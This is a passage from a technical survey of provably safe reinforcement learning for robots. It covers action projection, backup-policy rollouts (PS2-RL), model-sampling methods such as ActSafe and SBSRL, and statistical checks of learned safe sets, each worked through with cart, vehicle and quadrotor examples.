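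These counts exclude the random episodes used to collect the data, which could end in a violation. How well the model fit the data was also a poor indicator of safety. When each of those episodes repeated a single random action, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the correction worked less well.

### Several constraints at once

The closed form requires that at most one constraint be active, or limit the solution. Suppose the agent in the worked example also has to satisfy 0.1 + 0.4a₂ ≥ 0, where a₂ is the second action component. The requested action (1, 0) meets this constraint, but the corrected action (0.76, −0.32) violates it, because 0.1 − 0.128 = −0.028. The action closest to the requested one that satisfies both constraints is (0.67, −0.25).

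Finding the nearest safe action takes a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints. These can include limits on the action, which the closed form leaves out. With 17 joints, the solver finds 17 unknowns instead of checking 10¹⁷ candidates. If only a few constraints can be active together, the agent can also try every combination, such as the 45 possible pairs of ten constraints. Dalal and colleagues briefly tested merging two constraints into one by modelling the smaller of the two distances, and the results were similar in their simplest task.

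*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) calls this approach action projection. For a control-affine system, the rate of change of a barrier function is linear in the action, so limiting how fast the function may fall leads to a quadratic program. Finding a suitable barrier function is the harder part, especially when obstacles move. KBSE's correction is also a projection.

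A nonlinear model of the constraint avoids assuming linearity but brings back local minima. In the parked van example, the nearest gap can again be the one that is too narrow. Dalal and colleagues first tried such a model, with a penalty for violations and gradient descent on every action. It corrected unsafe actions, but it was slow, numerically unstable and needed a separate weight for each constraint.

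Several constraints can also combine to rule out every action. In the example above, the first two constraints require the first component to be at most 0.67. If another vehicle approaches from behind and a third constraint requires it to be at least 0.8, the program has no solution. A solution always exists if the constraint is to stay in a control-invariant set, but separate constraints on the margins do not guarantee one. The user therefore has to choose a fallback in advance for when the solver finds no solution, such as minimising the worst predicted violation.

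### Sampling for a safe action

If the user has a simulator but no formula for the constraint, the agent can test individual actions. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, use a search of this kind to correct actions during training:

1. The program draws several random directions from the requested action.
2. It moves along each direction, doubling its step until an action passes the safety test or leaves the allowed range.
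3. Where it finds a safe action, it repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the safe one to locate the border.
4. It chooses the safe border action closest to the request.
5. If no direction works, it searches a grid of actions and keeps refining it until it finds a safe one.

The safety test allows for inertia by using both the distance to an obstacle and the speed of approach. In high dimensions, most random directions are nearly parallel to the border, so the search has to go further to cross it. The table assumes a flat border, ten random directions and no limits on the action. Its second column gives the typical length of the best correction relative to the shortest possible one.

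| Action dimensions | Best of ten directions | Grid points with ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 times as long | 100 |
| 8 | 1.9 times as long | 100 million |
| 17 | 2.7 times as long | 10¹⁷ |

Longer corrections interfere more with the task and are more likely to leave the allowed range. The doubling steps can also skip over a narrow safe region. The program then falls back on the grid, which requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions.

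Li and colleagues reported no violations during training in four representative navigation tasks. The largest action space, for a four-legged robot, had eight dimensions. Their safety theorem assumes very short time steps, a simulator that matches the real system and no more than one critical obstacle at a time. Because of the last assumption, the theorem has much the same limitation as the closed-form correction.

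### Masking and replacing actions

Masking prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action. If there are only a few actions, the program can test each one and remove those that fail, but if actions are continuous, it needs a description of the whole set of allowed actions. Krasowski and colleagues approximate this set by a box with the same centre as the full action range, then shrink the policy's output to fit inside it.

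The box can be far smaller than the set it represents. Suppose each of 17 components runs from −1 to 1, and the only constraint is that their sum not exceed 8.5. More than 99.9% of actions satisfy it, but the largest box centred on 0 runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in every component and contains one action in 131,072. A suitable box may also not exist. If the cart at (0.5, 0.9) coasts for 0.1 time units, it must then brake with an acceleration of −0.94 or lower. The cart can still stop in time, but the allowed range no longer contains 0, so no box centred on 0 fits.

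Replacement is simpler. If the requested action fails the safety test, the agent executes a different one, either a random action from the safe set or one from a failsafe controller. The failsafe version needs only one action known to be safe, so it suits systems where describing the whole safe set would take too long. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a pendulum and a planar quadrotor, replacement did best on average over five learning algorithms, and all the provably safe methods stayed safe. These systems have only one or two action dimensions, so the ranking might not hold for a humanoid.

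The methods also affect exploration differently. Projection moves every unsafe action to the boundary of the safe set, so the agent tries boundary actions unusually often. A failsafe controller makes the agent repeat the same few actions. Random replacement explores the safe set more evenly, but the replacement doesn't depend on the action the policy chose.

Haroon and colleagues override the chosen action with a failsafe controller. The override predicts the tilt at the next decision, and if the tilt is too large, it substitutes a linear feedback controller's command and holds it for the shortest interval. On the three smaller systems, they verified that this command brings the linearised system closer to balance, as measured by a Lyapunov function.

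The same check fails for the full quadrotor. At the shortest interval, 0.04 seconds, repeating the failsafe command makes some deviations grow by 19% per step in the linear model, so overriding the policy could make matters worse. The policy never needed an override, so its record does not test this risk. Training with the override and its penalty did seem to help, because the quadrotor tilted about twice as much without either.

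### Correcting the policy or the environment

When the agent executes a corrected action, the training program has to account for the change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. If the correction is treated as part of the environment, the critic learns the return for the requested action, and the learning algorithm doesn't change. If the correction is treated as the last layer of the policy, the critic learns the return for the executed action, and the program has to differentiate through the correction.

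Both versions cause action aliasing, in which several requests lead to the same executed action. In the worked example, the requests (1, 0) and (0.88, −0.16) both become (0.76, −0.32) and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that the second was closer to being safe.

When the correction is in the policy, the loss of information is exact. Training multiplies the critic's slope by the Jacobian of the correction, the matrix that describes how the executed action responds to a small change in the request. For one active constraint this matrix is

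J = I − bbᵀ/‖b‖²,

which in the example has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying it by b gives zero. If the critic favours an action further inside the allowed region, the part of its slope that points along b disappears, and the policy keeps requesting unsafe actions. With two actions and two different active constraints, the whole slope disappears.

When the correction is part of the environment, an exact critic has the same problem, because it predicts the same value for all requests with the same outcome. But a learned critic's predictions for these requests are rarely exactly equal, and Markgraf and colleagues explain that its errors can leave enough slope for training to continue.

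They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. For algorithms with a random policy and a critic that depends only on the state, the training updates are also identical. The updates differ when the policy is deterministic. They trained deterministic policies with TD3, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on four tasks, with seven runs each. Correcting the action in the environment gave clearly better returns on a planar quadrotor, an energy management problem and a navigation task. On a pendulum, correcting it in the policy did slightly better. Several runs with the correction in the policy failed to converge.

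A penalty proportional to the squared length of the correction distinguishes the aliased requests. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.16 for (1, 0) and 0.04 for (0.88, −0.16). If the environment applies the correction, the user can subtract the penalty from the reward. If the policy applies it, the Jacobian would still cancel the useful part of the slope, so the penalty has to enter the policy's training another way. Markgraf and colleagues tested adding it directly to the policy's loss and training a second critic to predict future penalties from the requested action.

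With these changes, at least one version with the correction in the policy matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task. The second critic did better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and energy management, where safe actions also tend to be good for the task. Adding the penalty to the loss worked better for navigation, where the shortest route runs close to obstacles. The main comparison shows each modified method with the best of four penalty weights, which somewhat overstates its performance. On the pendulum, a large weight made the environment version much worse.

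Correction in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computation, mostly to calculate the Jacobian. A user can therefore start with correction in the environment and a modest penalty, and move it into the policy only if the returns justify the extra time.

Li and colleagues penalise how much less safe the simulator predicts the requested action would have been than the executed one. In a navigation task with four hazards, this led to fewer violations than penalising the length of the correction. A small change in steering can matter much more near an obstacle than in open space.

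## Simulating forward from the current state

A table or network that represents the safety value must be accurate in every state the agent might reach. An agent with a model of the dynamics can instead test each state when it gets there. It simulates a fixed fallback controller, the backup policy, from the current state. The state is safe if this simulated path, or rollout, meets the constraint at every step and ends in the base region, a small set of states that the user has already proved safe.

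### Certifying one state of the cart

The cart's backup policy brakes fully until the cart stops and then keeps it at rest. Its base region is the set of all states at rest on the track, because an acceleration of 0 keeps the cart there forever. From (0.5, 0.9), with steps of 0.1 time units, the rollout passes through p = 0.585, 0.660, 0.725, 0.780, 0.825, 0.860, 0.885 and 0.900 and comes to rest at 0.905. It never leaves the track, so the state is safe. The test required nine evaluations of the dynamics and no table. From (0.5, 1.1), the rollout is off the track at p = 1.025 after seven steps, so the state fails the test.

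To test an action, the agent simulates taking it for one step and then following the backup policy. If the cart at (0.5, 0.9) coasts for one step and then brakes, it stops at 0.995 and the action passes. If it accelerates first, it stops at 1.095 and the action fails.

An agent that starts in a passing state can stay safe forever. If its preferred action leads to another passing state, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the backup action, and the rest of the old rollout is still a valid plan from the next state. The passing states therefore form a control-invariant set, although nobody has computed the whole set.

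A state that fails the test may still be recoverable. A backup policy that brakes at half strength needs a distance of v² to stop instead of v²/2, so at p = 0.5 it certifies speeds only up to 0.71, while full braking certifies speeds up to 1. A short simulation can also reject recoverable states. Full braking can remove only 0.5 of speed in 0.5 time units, so every state with a speed above 0.5 fails. A poor backup policy or a short horizon makes the agent too cautious, but neither can cause the test to certify an unsafe state as long as the model is right.

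### From a switch to a limit on the action

Model predictive shielding applies this test to the next state, taking the task policy's action if the state passes and the backup action if it doesn't. The switch can be abrupt, and the task policy receives no signal as the agent approaches the border between states that pass and states that fail.

A backup control barrier function turns the rollout into limits on the current action. Suppose the cart at (0.5, 0.9) accelerates at a for a moment instead of braking at −1. Its velocity is then higher than planned, in proportion to a + 1, and its predicted position a time t ahead shifts in proportion to t·(a + 1). The margin at that point of the rollout falls at the same rate. The rule is that no margin may fall faster than a constant times its current size. With a constant of 4, this means

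t·(a + 1) ≤ 4 · (predicted margin at time t).

| Time ahead | Predicted position | Predicted margin | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 1 (the cart's own limit) |
| 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.175 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.885 | 0.115 | −0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.095 | −0.58 |

The last row is the strictest, so the cart has to brake at 0.58 or harder. The switch would have let it coast for one more step. The limits are more cautious, but they make the agent slow down gradually, and some action always satisfies them because full braking (a = −1) makes the left-hand side zero. One more constraint of the same kind ensures that the rollout still ends in the base region.

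For a control-affine system, all these limits are linear in the action, so the agent can find the closest allowed action with a quadratic program, as in the previous section. It doesn't need a formula for the safe set, but it needs a good backup policy, which engineers have usually designed by hand.

### PS2-RL: a learned backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) trains the backup policy instead. Its method, PS2-RL, first learns to return to the base region and then learns the task.

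The base region is the only part that needs a separate proof. Yun and colleagues linearise the dynamics around an equilibrium, such as a quadrotor hovering at a height of 2 metres, and design a linear feedback controller for it. The base region is an ellipsoid around the equilibrium. It must be small enough that the constraint holds throughout it, the controller never exceeds the motors' limits, and the terms the linearisation drops cannot push the system out. They prove that a small enough ellipsoid always exists if linear feedback can stabilise the system near the equilibrium.

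For the quadrotor, the motor limits allow an ellipsoid of size up to 12.4 (measured by the controller's quadratic function), and Yun and colleagues use 8. Their ellipsoid reaches a height of 2.49 metres, below the 3-metre ceiling. They give no figure for the third condition, the linearisation error, although the rest of the guarantee depends on it.

Outside the base region, a neural network acts as the backup policy. Yun and colleagues train it to maximise a safe-arrival value, which is βᴺ if the policy reaches the base region in N steps without a violation and 0 if it never does. With b(s) = 1 in the base region, c(s) = 1 in states that are neither in the base region nor in violation, and both 0 elsewhere, the value satisfies

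Q(s, a) = b(s) + β·c(s)·Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the backup policy's action there. The update is a contraction, so it has a single solution. Discounting also does less harm here than in a worst-margin critic, where it can make a lost state look safe. The exact safe-arrival value is positive whenever the policy arrives and zero whenever it doesn't, for any β between 0 and 1.

Since βᴺ is larger for a smaller N, the ideal backup policy takes the fastest safe route to the base region. It gets there within the simulated horizon whenever any policy can, so it certifies as many states as possible. Training starts close to the base region and moves outwards as the success rate rises. Otherwise the network would rarely reach it and would have little to learn from.

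### Why the learned policy needs no certificate

When an agent relies on a safety critic's prediction to decide whether a state is safe, an overestimate can be dangerous. PS2-RL discards the critic's predictions after training and tests a state by simulating the backup policy from it. The state passes only if the rollout satisfies the constraint and reaches the base region. Poor training therefore shrinks the certified set without adding unsafe states to it.

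In the second phase, Yun and colleagues freeze the backup policy and train the task policy with soft actor-critic. A final layer projects each requested action onto the allowed set, and the training gradients pass through this layer. The safety theorem holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, because it concerns only the projected action.

### A vehicle in a lane

The first test used a unicycle model, a simple vehicle model whose three state dimensions are lateral position, speed and heading. The vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre and within 60° of the lane's direction while following a sine curve that reaches 2.5 metres from the centre.

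The learned backup policy certified 33% of a grid of 201 × 121 × 201 states, compared with 23% for a linear controller. It certified 99.1% of the states that the linear controller could recover from. Some of the uncertified states are also recoverable, but the simulation covered only one second. At 12 metres per second, the highest speed in the grid, the vehicle needs at least 1.3 seconds to slow down to the base region's speed range.

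In a separate study, Yun and colleagues trained a backup policy for a three-second horizon. The states it certified as safe covered 98.18% of the maximal safe set computed by a grid solver. However, this figure is for a single cross-section at 5 metres per second, the speed at the centre of the base region, where recovery is probably easiest.

### A quadrotor under a ceiling

The second test used a quadrotor with ten state dimensions: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. The quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop with a full flip while staying below 3 metres, although the top of the loop was at 3.5 metres.

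A grid over ten dimensions was infeasible, so Yun and colleagues measured recovery from states near the loop. The learned backup policy returned safely from 84% of them, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. The largest gain was for states just below the ceiling, where the learned policy raised the recovery rate from 35.5% to 69.3%. These percentages come from a sample chosen for the task, so they don't measure how much of the whole safe set the policy covers.

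For each method, the table combines ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The errors are typical distances from the reference path.

| Method | Unicycle: lateral error | Unicycle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
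| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Barrier function without rollouts | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Expected-cost limit, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Expected-cost limit, CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

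No safe controller can bring these errors to zero, because both reference paths leave the safe region. The smallest possible errors are about 0.35 metres for the unicycle and 0.19 metres for the quadrotor, even for a vehicle that could move freely within its limits.

The comparison between the two versions of PS2-RL is the most informative, since they differ only in the backup policy. On the quadrotor, learning the backup policy cut the position error by more than half. The barrier function was at a disadvantage there because its constraint could act only on thrust, not rotation. Yun and colleagues attribute shielding's violations on the unicycle to rapid switching near the lane's edge, but the starting states may also have contributed. All methods used PS2-RL's starting states, which had to pass the test with PS2-RL's own backup policy, and shielding's recovery policy may have been unable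 to recover from some of them.

Yun and colleagues also removed the projection layer from the best-tracking quadrotor policy after training. The quadrotor then flew above the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by 0.49 metres on average, which is almost as far as the reference loop goes above it. The task policy had learned to rely on the layer rather than to avoid the ceiling. Adding the layer to an ordinary tracking policy only at test time kept every episode safe, but training through the layer gave tracking errors that were 41 to 45% smaller.

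### What a rollout costs

The limits on the action require the sensitivity of each predicted state to the current one. This is an n × n matrix for n state dimensions, and the program updates it at each of N simulated steps by multiplying it by another n × n matrix. The computation therefore grows as

N·n³.

Going from three dimensions to ten multiplies the rollout's computation by 37 for the same number of steps. A grid with the unicycle's average resolution, about 170 values per axis, would grow from 4.9 million points to about 2 × 10²². The grid covers every state, while the rollout covers only one, so the agent has to repeat the rollout at every step. A robot can still do this fast enough. The quadrotor's policy took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics card, and the quadrotor needs a decision only every 20 milliseconds.

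The quadratic program adds little computation. It has one unknown per motor command, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of constraints. The quadrotor's program has 110 constraints: 101 for the ceiling along the rollout, one for the base region and eight for the motor limits. Adding two walls raised the total to 312 constraints and increased the decision time by 32%. The quadrotor again had no violations in 10,000 episodes.

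For a humanoid with 58 state dimensions, calculating the sensitivities would take about 195 times as much computation as for the quadrotor. Yun and colleagues suggest tracking only the directions that the current action can affect, which reduces the computation so that it grows as N·n²·(m + 1), where m is the number of motor commands. With 29 commands, this would roughly halve the humanoid's computation.

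The formula doesn't include the search for a good backup policy. Training took 14 minutes for the unicycle and 40 for the quadrotor, but no formula gives the time for a humanoid. A backup network that recovers from few states would still be safe, but it would restrict the task policy to a small part of the state space. High dimension can therefore still cause problems by making the certified set small, even though the method doesn't need a large table.

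### The conditions behind the guarantee

PS2-RL needs exact, deterministic dynamics, either as equations or as a simulator that can supply derivatives, though the guarantees are weaker with a simulator. The agent must also start in a certified state, because otherwise there may be no action that satisfies the limits.

The program checks the constraint only at the simulated steps, so safety between them depends on a small enough step and a bound on how fast the system can change. The derivation also assumes that the rollout varies smoothly with the starting state. This assumption can fail at the edge of the base region, where control switches abruptly from the network to the linear controller.

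Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL only in simulation, with the same dynamics that the method used for its rollouts. If the model is wrong, the test can accept a lost state. In the cart example, the state (0.5, 0.9) passes, but an outside push of 0.2 against the brakes makes it a lost state. If the user knows such a push is possible, the agent can simulate braking at 0.8 instead of 1 and reject the state. Otherwise it has to learn the dynamics while staying safe.

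### Simulating every plausible model

Suppose the agent knows only that the cart's full braking strength lies between 0.8 and 1.2. It can run the same rollout for several strengths in this range and accept a state only if all of them pass. From (0.5, 0.9), the average strength of 1 stops the cart at 0.905, which would pass, but 0.8 stops it at 1.006, so the state fails. If braking tests at lower speeds narrow the range to between 0.95 and 1.05, the cart stops at 0.926 in the worst rollout and the state passes.

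Model predictive control can apply this idea at every time step by planning a path that meets the constraint under all plausible models. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prajapat and colleagues have done this with models sampled from a Gaussian process, and also required each plan to yield enough new information. The drawback is that the agent must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

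The next two methods avoid this by choosing a whole policy before each episode. They simulate the task policy without a backup manoeuvre and use the weaker kind of constraint, which limits the expected total cost of an episode to d.

### ActSafe: explore first, then perform

The ActSafe algorithm (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) starts with at least one policy that the user knows is safe. It models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives an interval for each coordinate of the predicted next state. A dynamics function is plausible if it stays within every interval computed so far. The pessimistic cost P(π) of a policy π is its highest expected total cost under any plausible function.

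The safe set grows by similarity between policies. A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the expected cost can change when the agent switches from π′ to π. This is the Lipschitz test again, with policies in place of states. For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe runs the safe policy whose path promises to pass through the most uncertain states and actions. It then switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set.

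An agent needs to explore for the sake of safety because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set. If it only pursues reward, it has no reason to collect the data that would prove such a policy safe. Similarly, As and colleagues object that safety filters can keep an agent safe but make it explore arbitrarily badly.

With a Gaussian process, they prove that every episode satisfies the cost limit with high probability and that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. But the test based on the distance D is extremely strict. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics are both 1. If the actions of two policies always differ by 0.001, D is about 100, which is as large as the highest possible total cost, so the test could never add the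 second policy.

The larger experiments use a practical version with a neural world model, a network that learns to predict the consequences of actions, even from camera images. On two sets of benchmark tasks, Safety Gym and RWRL, As and colleagues report significantly fewer violations but don't claim to eliminate them. The proof doesn't cover this version. Vignola and colleagues point out that finding the worst plausible model is generally intractable, so implementations replace that search with heuristics and lose the guarantee.

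### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

Vignola and colleagues replace the search for the worst model with a finite number of sampled ones. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

1. Before learning begins, the program draws M random dynamics functions from the Gaussian process.
2. At the start of each episode, it clips every function to the current confidence intervals, so new data pull the functions towards the true dynamics.
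3. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under all M functions. The policy's predicted path must also have a total uncertainty above a threshold.
4. The agent runs the policy for one episode, and the program updates the Gaussian process.
5. When no safe policy reaches the uncertainty threshold any more, the program drops that requirement and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward.

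The uncertainty threshold replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase. If the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, the threshold has no effect and the agent gives up no reward to explore.

The proof relies on at least one sampled function being close to the true dynamics everywhere, within some distance ζ. If the policy is safe under that function with Δ to spare, it is also safe on the real system. The required number of samples is

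M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where δ is the permitted failure probability, n the number of state dimensions and B a bound on the kernel norm of the error in the initial model. The term φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even if φ is set to zero, δ = 0.05 and B = 2 give 163 samples for two state dimensions and about 1.5 billion for ten. Sampling thus avoids a grid over states, but the guarantee still requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension.

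The allowance Δ is also hard to keep small, because it grows with the square of the episode length. With two state dimensions, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a noise level of 0.1, Δ is about 141,000 times ζ. To keep Δ below 1, the closest sample would have to match the true dynamics to within 0.000007 at every state and action.

The optimality proof also requires a kernel for which the cube of the information gain grows more slowly than the number of measurements. By the bound from Vakili and colleagues, a Matérn kernel meets this condition if the combined dimension of state and action is less than ν. For ν = 5/2, this rules out even a pendulum, which has three dimensions (angle, velocity and torque). A smoother kernel would allow more dimensions but requires stronger assumptions about the dynamics.

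### What the experiments used

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. In five runs per task, it kept the cost within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. When they applied the limit only to the average model, the cost exceeded it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

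These runs support the idea of checking several models, but they don't meet the theorem's conditions. The third column of the table describes a later test on a real model car.

| | Safety theorem | Pendulum and cart-pole | Race car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | From the formula for M | 30 | 5 |
| Kind of model | Complete functions from a Gaussian process | Gaussian process, with a fresh draw at every simulated step | Neural networks |
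| Cost limit | Exact | Penalty with a fixed weight | Penalty with an adjusted weight |

Vignola and colleagues also compared three ways of sampling from the Gaussian process. The version from the theorem and the version with fresh draws had no violations. The third version, which drew new complete functions in every episode, had small violations on the cart-pole task. The reported average and spread are consistent with one bad run out of five.

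The race car was a remote-controlled model that had to drive around a stack of tyres, making 60 decisions per second. It had seven state dimensions and two actions, but because of delays in the sensors and motors, the networks also needed earlier measurements, which brought their input to 45 numbers. A Gaussian process would have been too slow for this much data. Vignola and colleagues say that the neural version is a heuristic to which the theorems don't apply.

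The car started with five networks trained on recorded drives, then learned on the track. In three runs, it improved on its initial policy and kept the kinetic energy lost in collisions within the set limit. A version that used the networks' average prediction lost more energy in collisions. But networks trained on the same recordings can share the same error, and their agreement would then make the predictions seem more reliable than they are.

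For a robot that must never fail, the limit on expected cost, d, is a more basic problem than the choice of model, because any d above 0 allows occasional crashes. Setting d to 0 would rule them out, but SBSRL requires an expected cost of at most d − Δ, which would then be negative. Costs are never negative, so no policy would meet the requirement. Vignola and colleagues name guarantees for every state as future work.

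### Where safe exploration stops

The agent can collect data only inside the safe set, and it needs a better model to prove that more states are safe. Exploration ends in an equilibrium, where no measurement inside the set would improve the model enough to enlarge the set.

For example, suppose the cart's actual braking strength is 1 at every speed, but the agent must allow for it to vary by up to 1 per unit of speed. The agent can measure the strength to within 0.1. If it has tested speeds up to v, the worst plausible strength at a higher speed v′ is 0.9 − (v′ − v). Starting at p = 0.5, the cart stops in time if v′² is no larger than this strength. An agent that has tested speeds up to 0.5 can certify speeds up to 0.785. Testing up to each new limit then raises the limit to 0.891, 0.929 and 0.942.

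The certified speed approaches 0.949, the square root of 0.9, and never reaches the true limit of 1. At 0.949, further tests at any certified speed add no information, because the remaining uncertainty comes from measurement error. More precise measurements would bring the certified speed closer to 1.

SBSRL's stopping rule applies at a similar point, when every policy in the safe set has an uncertainty below the threshold. The theorem then guarantees a nearly optimal reward only among policies that the agent could reach from the initial safe ones through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, but every policy in between hits it. If the initial policy passes on the left, the guarantee does not cover the right-hand route, even if that route is much shorter.

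## Checking a learned safe set

A trained network labels some states safe, and the user has to decide how far to trust those labels. The strongest claim is that every state labelled safe is safe. This requires a proof, which applies to the model of the dynamics rather than to the robot itself. A weaker claim is that a state drawn at random from a stated distribution is safe with high probability, such as 99.9%. Some states labelled safe may then be unsafe, and the user won't know which ones. The weakest claim is that no failure occurred in testing. Tests without failures support a probability only if they were independent and their starting states came from the distribution the user cares about.

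### Why a low average error is not enough

A low average error does not show that any particular state is safe. Suppose a network reproduces the cart's safety value exactly, except that it outputs 0 wherever the true value lies between −0.1 and 0. Over the box |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 2, its average error is only 0.002, but 6% of the states it labels safe are unsafe.

The average error limits how common large errors can be. If it is 0.002, at most 4% of the states in the box can have an error above 0.05, because more would push the average above 0.002. But this doesn't show whether any particular state is among them. The user also rarely knows the average error, since measuring it requires the true V.

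Accuracy becomes misleading in high dimensions because safe states are rare. The cart's safe set has an area of 16/3 and the box has an area of 8, so a uniform sample from the box is safe with probability 2/3. Ten independent carts are all safe with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. A network that labelled every state of the ten carts unsafe would be 98.3% accurate. A thousand uniform samples would contain only about 17 safe states, so tests for false-safe errors should draw states from the set that the network labels safe.

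### The margin rule and its price

A bound on the largest error is much more useful than an average. Write V̂ for the learned value and suppose that it differs from V by at most ε at every state. If V̂(s) is above ε, then

V(s) ≥ V̂(s) − ε > 0,

so s is safe. The user can therefore remove every false-safe state by raising the threshold from 0 to ε. The bound has to hold everywhere, and only a proof can establish that, such as the one Solanki and colleagues obtained for a two-dimensional system.

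The higher threshold also removes safe states. Suppose the network is in fact perfect, but the user can only prove that its error is at most ε. The cart then keeps the states where both |p| and |p + v|v|/2| are at most 1 − ε. This is the original safe set with every position multiplied by 1 − ε and every velocity by √(1 − ε), so its area shrinks by a factor of

(1 − ε)^1.5.

For several independent carts, the factors multiply. If the network also underestimates V by ε everywhere, only states with a true value above 2ε remain. The table shows both cases for ε = 0.05.

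| Carts | State dimensions | Kept by a perfect network | Kept if the network underestimates by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 93% | 85% |
| 10 | 20 | 46% | 21% |
| 29 | 58 | 11% | 1% |

Keeping 93% of the volume for ten carts would require an error bound of about 0.005. The required accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of carts, while the size of a grid grows exponentially. The lost volume may also matter less than it seems, because in the perfect case every rejected state has at least one cart whose safety value is 0.05 or less, and a cautious policy would rarely enter such states.

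### No failures in n tests

Without a bound on the error, the user can run the policy and count failures. If the policy fails with probability q in each test, n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives roughly

q = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the user can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/n.

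Yun and colleagues trained ten quadrotor policies with PS2-RL, and each completed 1,000 test episodes without a violation. For each policy, the rule gives a failure probability of at most 0.3%. At that rate, a robot flying 1,000 episodes a day would fail about three times daily. Pooling all 10,000 episodes lowers the limit to 0.03%, but that figure describes the average of the ten policies, and a user normally deploys only one. PS2-RL does not depend on this count because it also has a safety proof for its model, but for most learned policies, test counts are the only evidence of safety.

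The rule is slightly too cautious for small n. For five tests, as with KBSE, it gives 60% instead of the exact 45%. The numerator rises to about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid failed in about two of 4,096 walks, so its failure probability could be as high as 0.15%.

Choosing a policy by its test record invalidates the rule. Suppose a user trains 20 policies that each fail in 0.3% of episodes, and tests each one on 1,000 episodes. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 64%. The user should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes, and should fix the number of episodes in advance.

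Demonstrating a failure probability below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. That is feasible in a fast simulator but rarely on a real robot. The number of tests doesn't depend on the dimension of the state, which makes testing attractive for large systems.

### Correcting the threshold by sampling

Lin and Bansal combine the margin rule with this kind of testing. Their method uses the controller defined by the learned value function and does not need a bound on the network's error. This controller always takes the action that raises the learned value fastest.

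Let δ be the highest learned value of any state from which this controller fails. Every state with a learned value above δ is safe, because this controller does not fail from it and a state is lost only if every controller fails from it. The user can measure δ in simulation without knowing V.

Finding δ exactly would require a search over all states, so the program estimates it:

1. It starts with no threshold, so that every state counts as a candidate.
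2. It draws N random states from those with a learned value above the current threshold.
3. It simulates the controller from each of them until the end of the horizon.
4. If any run fails, it raises the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed states and returns to step 2 with new samples.
5. If no run fails, it stops and returns the states above the threshold as the corrected safe set.

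The user chooses the share ε of the corrected set that may be lost and the probability β that the guarantee is wrong because of an unlucky sample. The number of samples per round must be at least

N = (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1).

Lin and Bansal use ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives N = 75,683. If the program stops by itself, they can state with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ that at most 0.1% of the corrected set is lost. Requiring such high confidence adds little computation because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, but reducing ε tenfold takes ten times as many simulations.

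The last round is a test with no failures, so it can be used to check the formula. If the controller failed from more than 0.1% of the set, the probability of 75,683 runs without a failure would be below 0.999^75,683, or about 10⁻³³. The program could stop by luck in any round, but it usually needs only three or four rounds, so the stated confidence still holds by a wide margin.

Lin and Bansal applied the correction to networks trained with DeepReach, then tested each corrected set with a million new samples.

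| Problem | Dimensions | Share of the learned safe set removed | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding a circle | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | not reported | 5 |
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 26% | 5 |

For the single car, δ was −0.0016, so the network was slightly too cautious and the correction enlarged the safe set. Lin and Bansal suggest that the 26% loss in nine dimensions reflects less accurate learning in larger systems, although one example per size is weak evidence.

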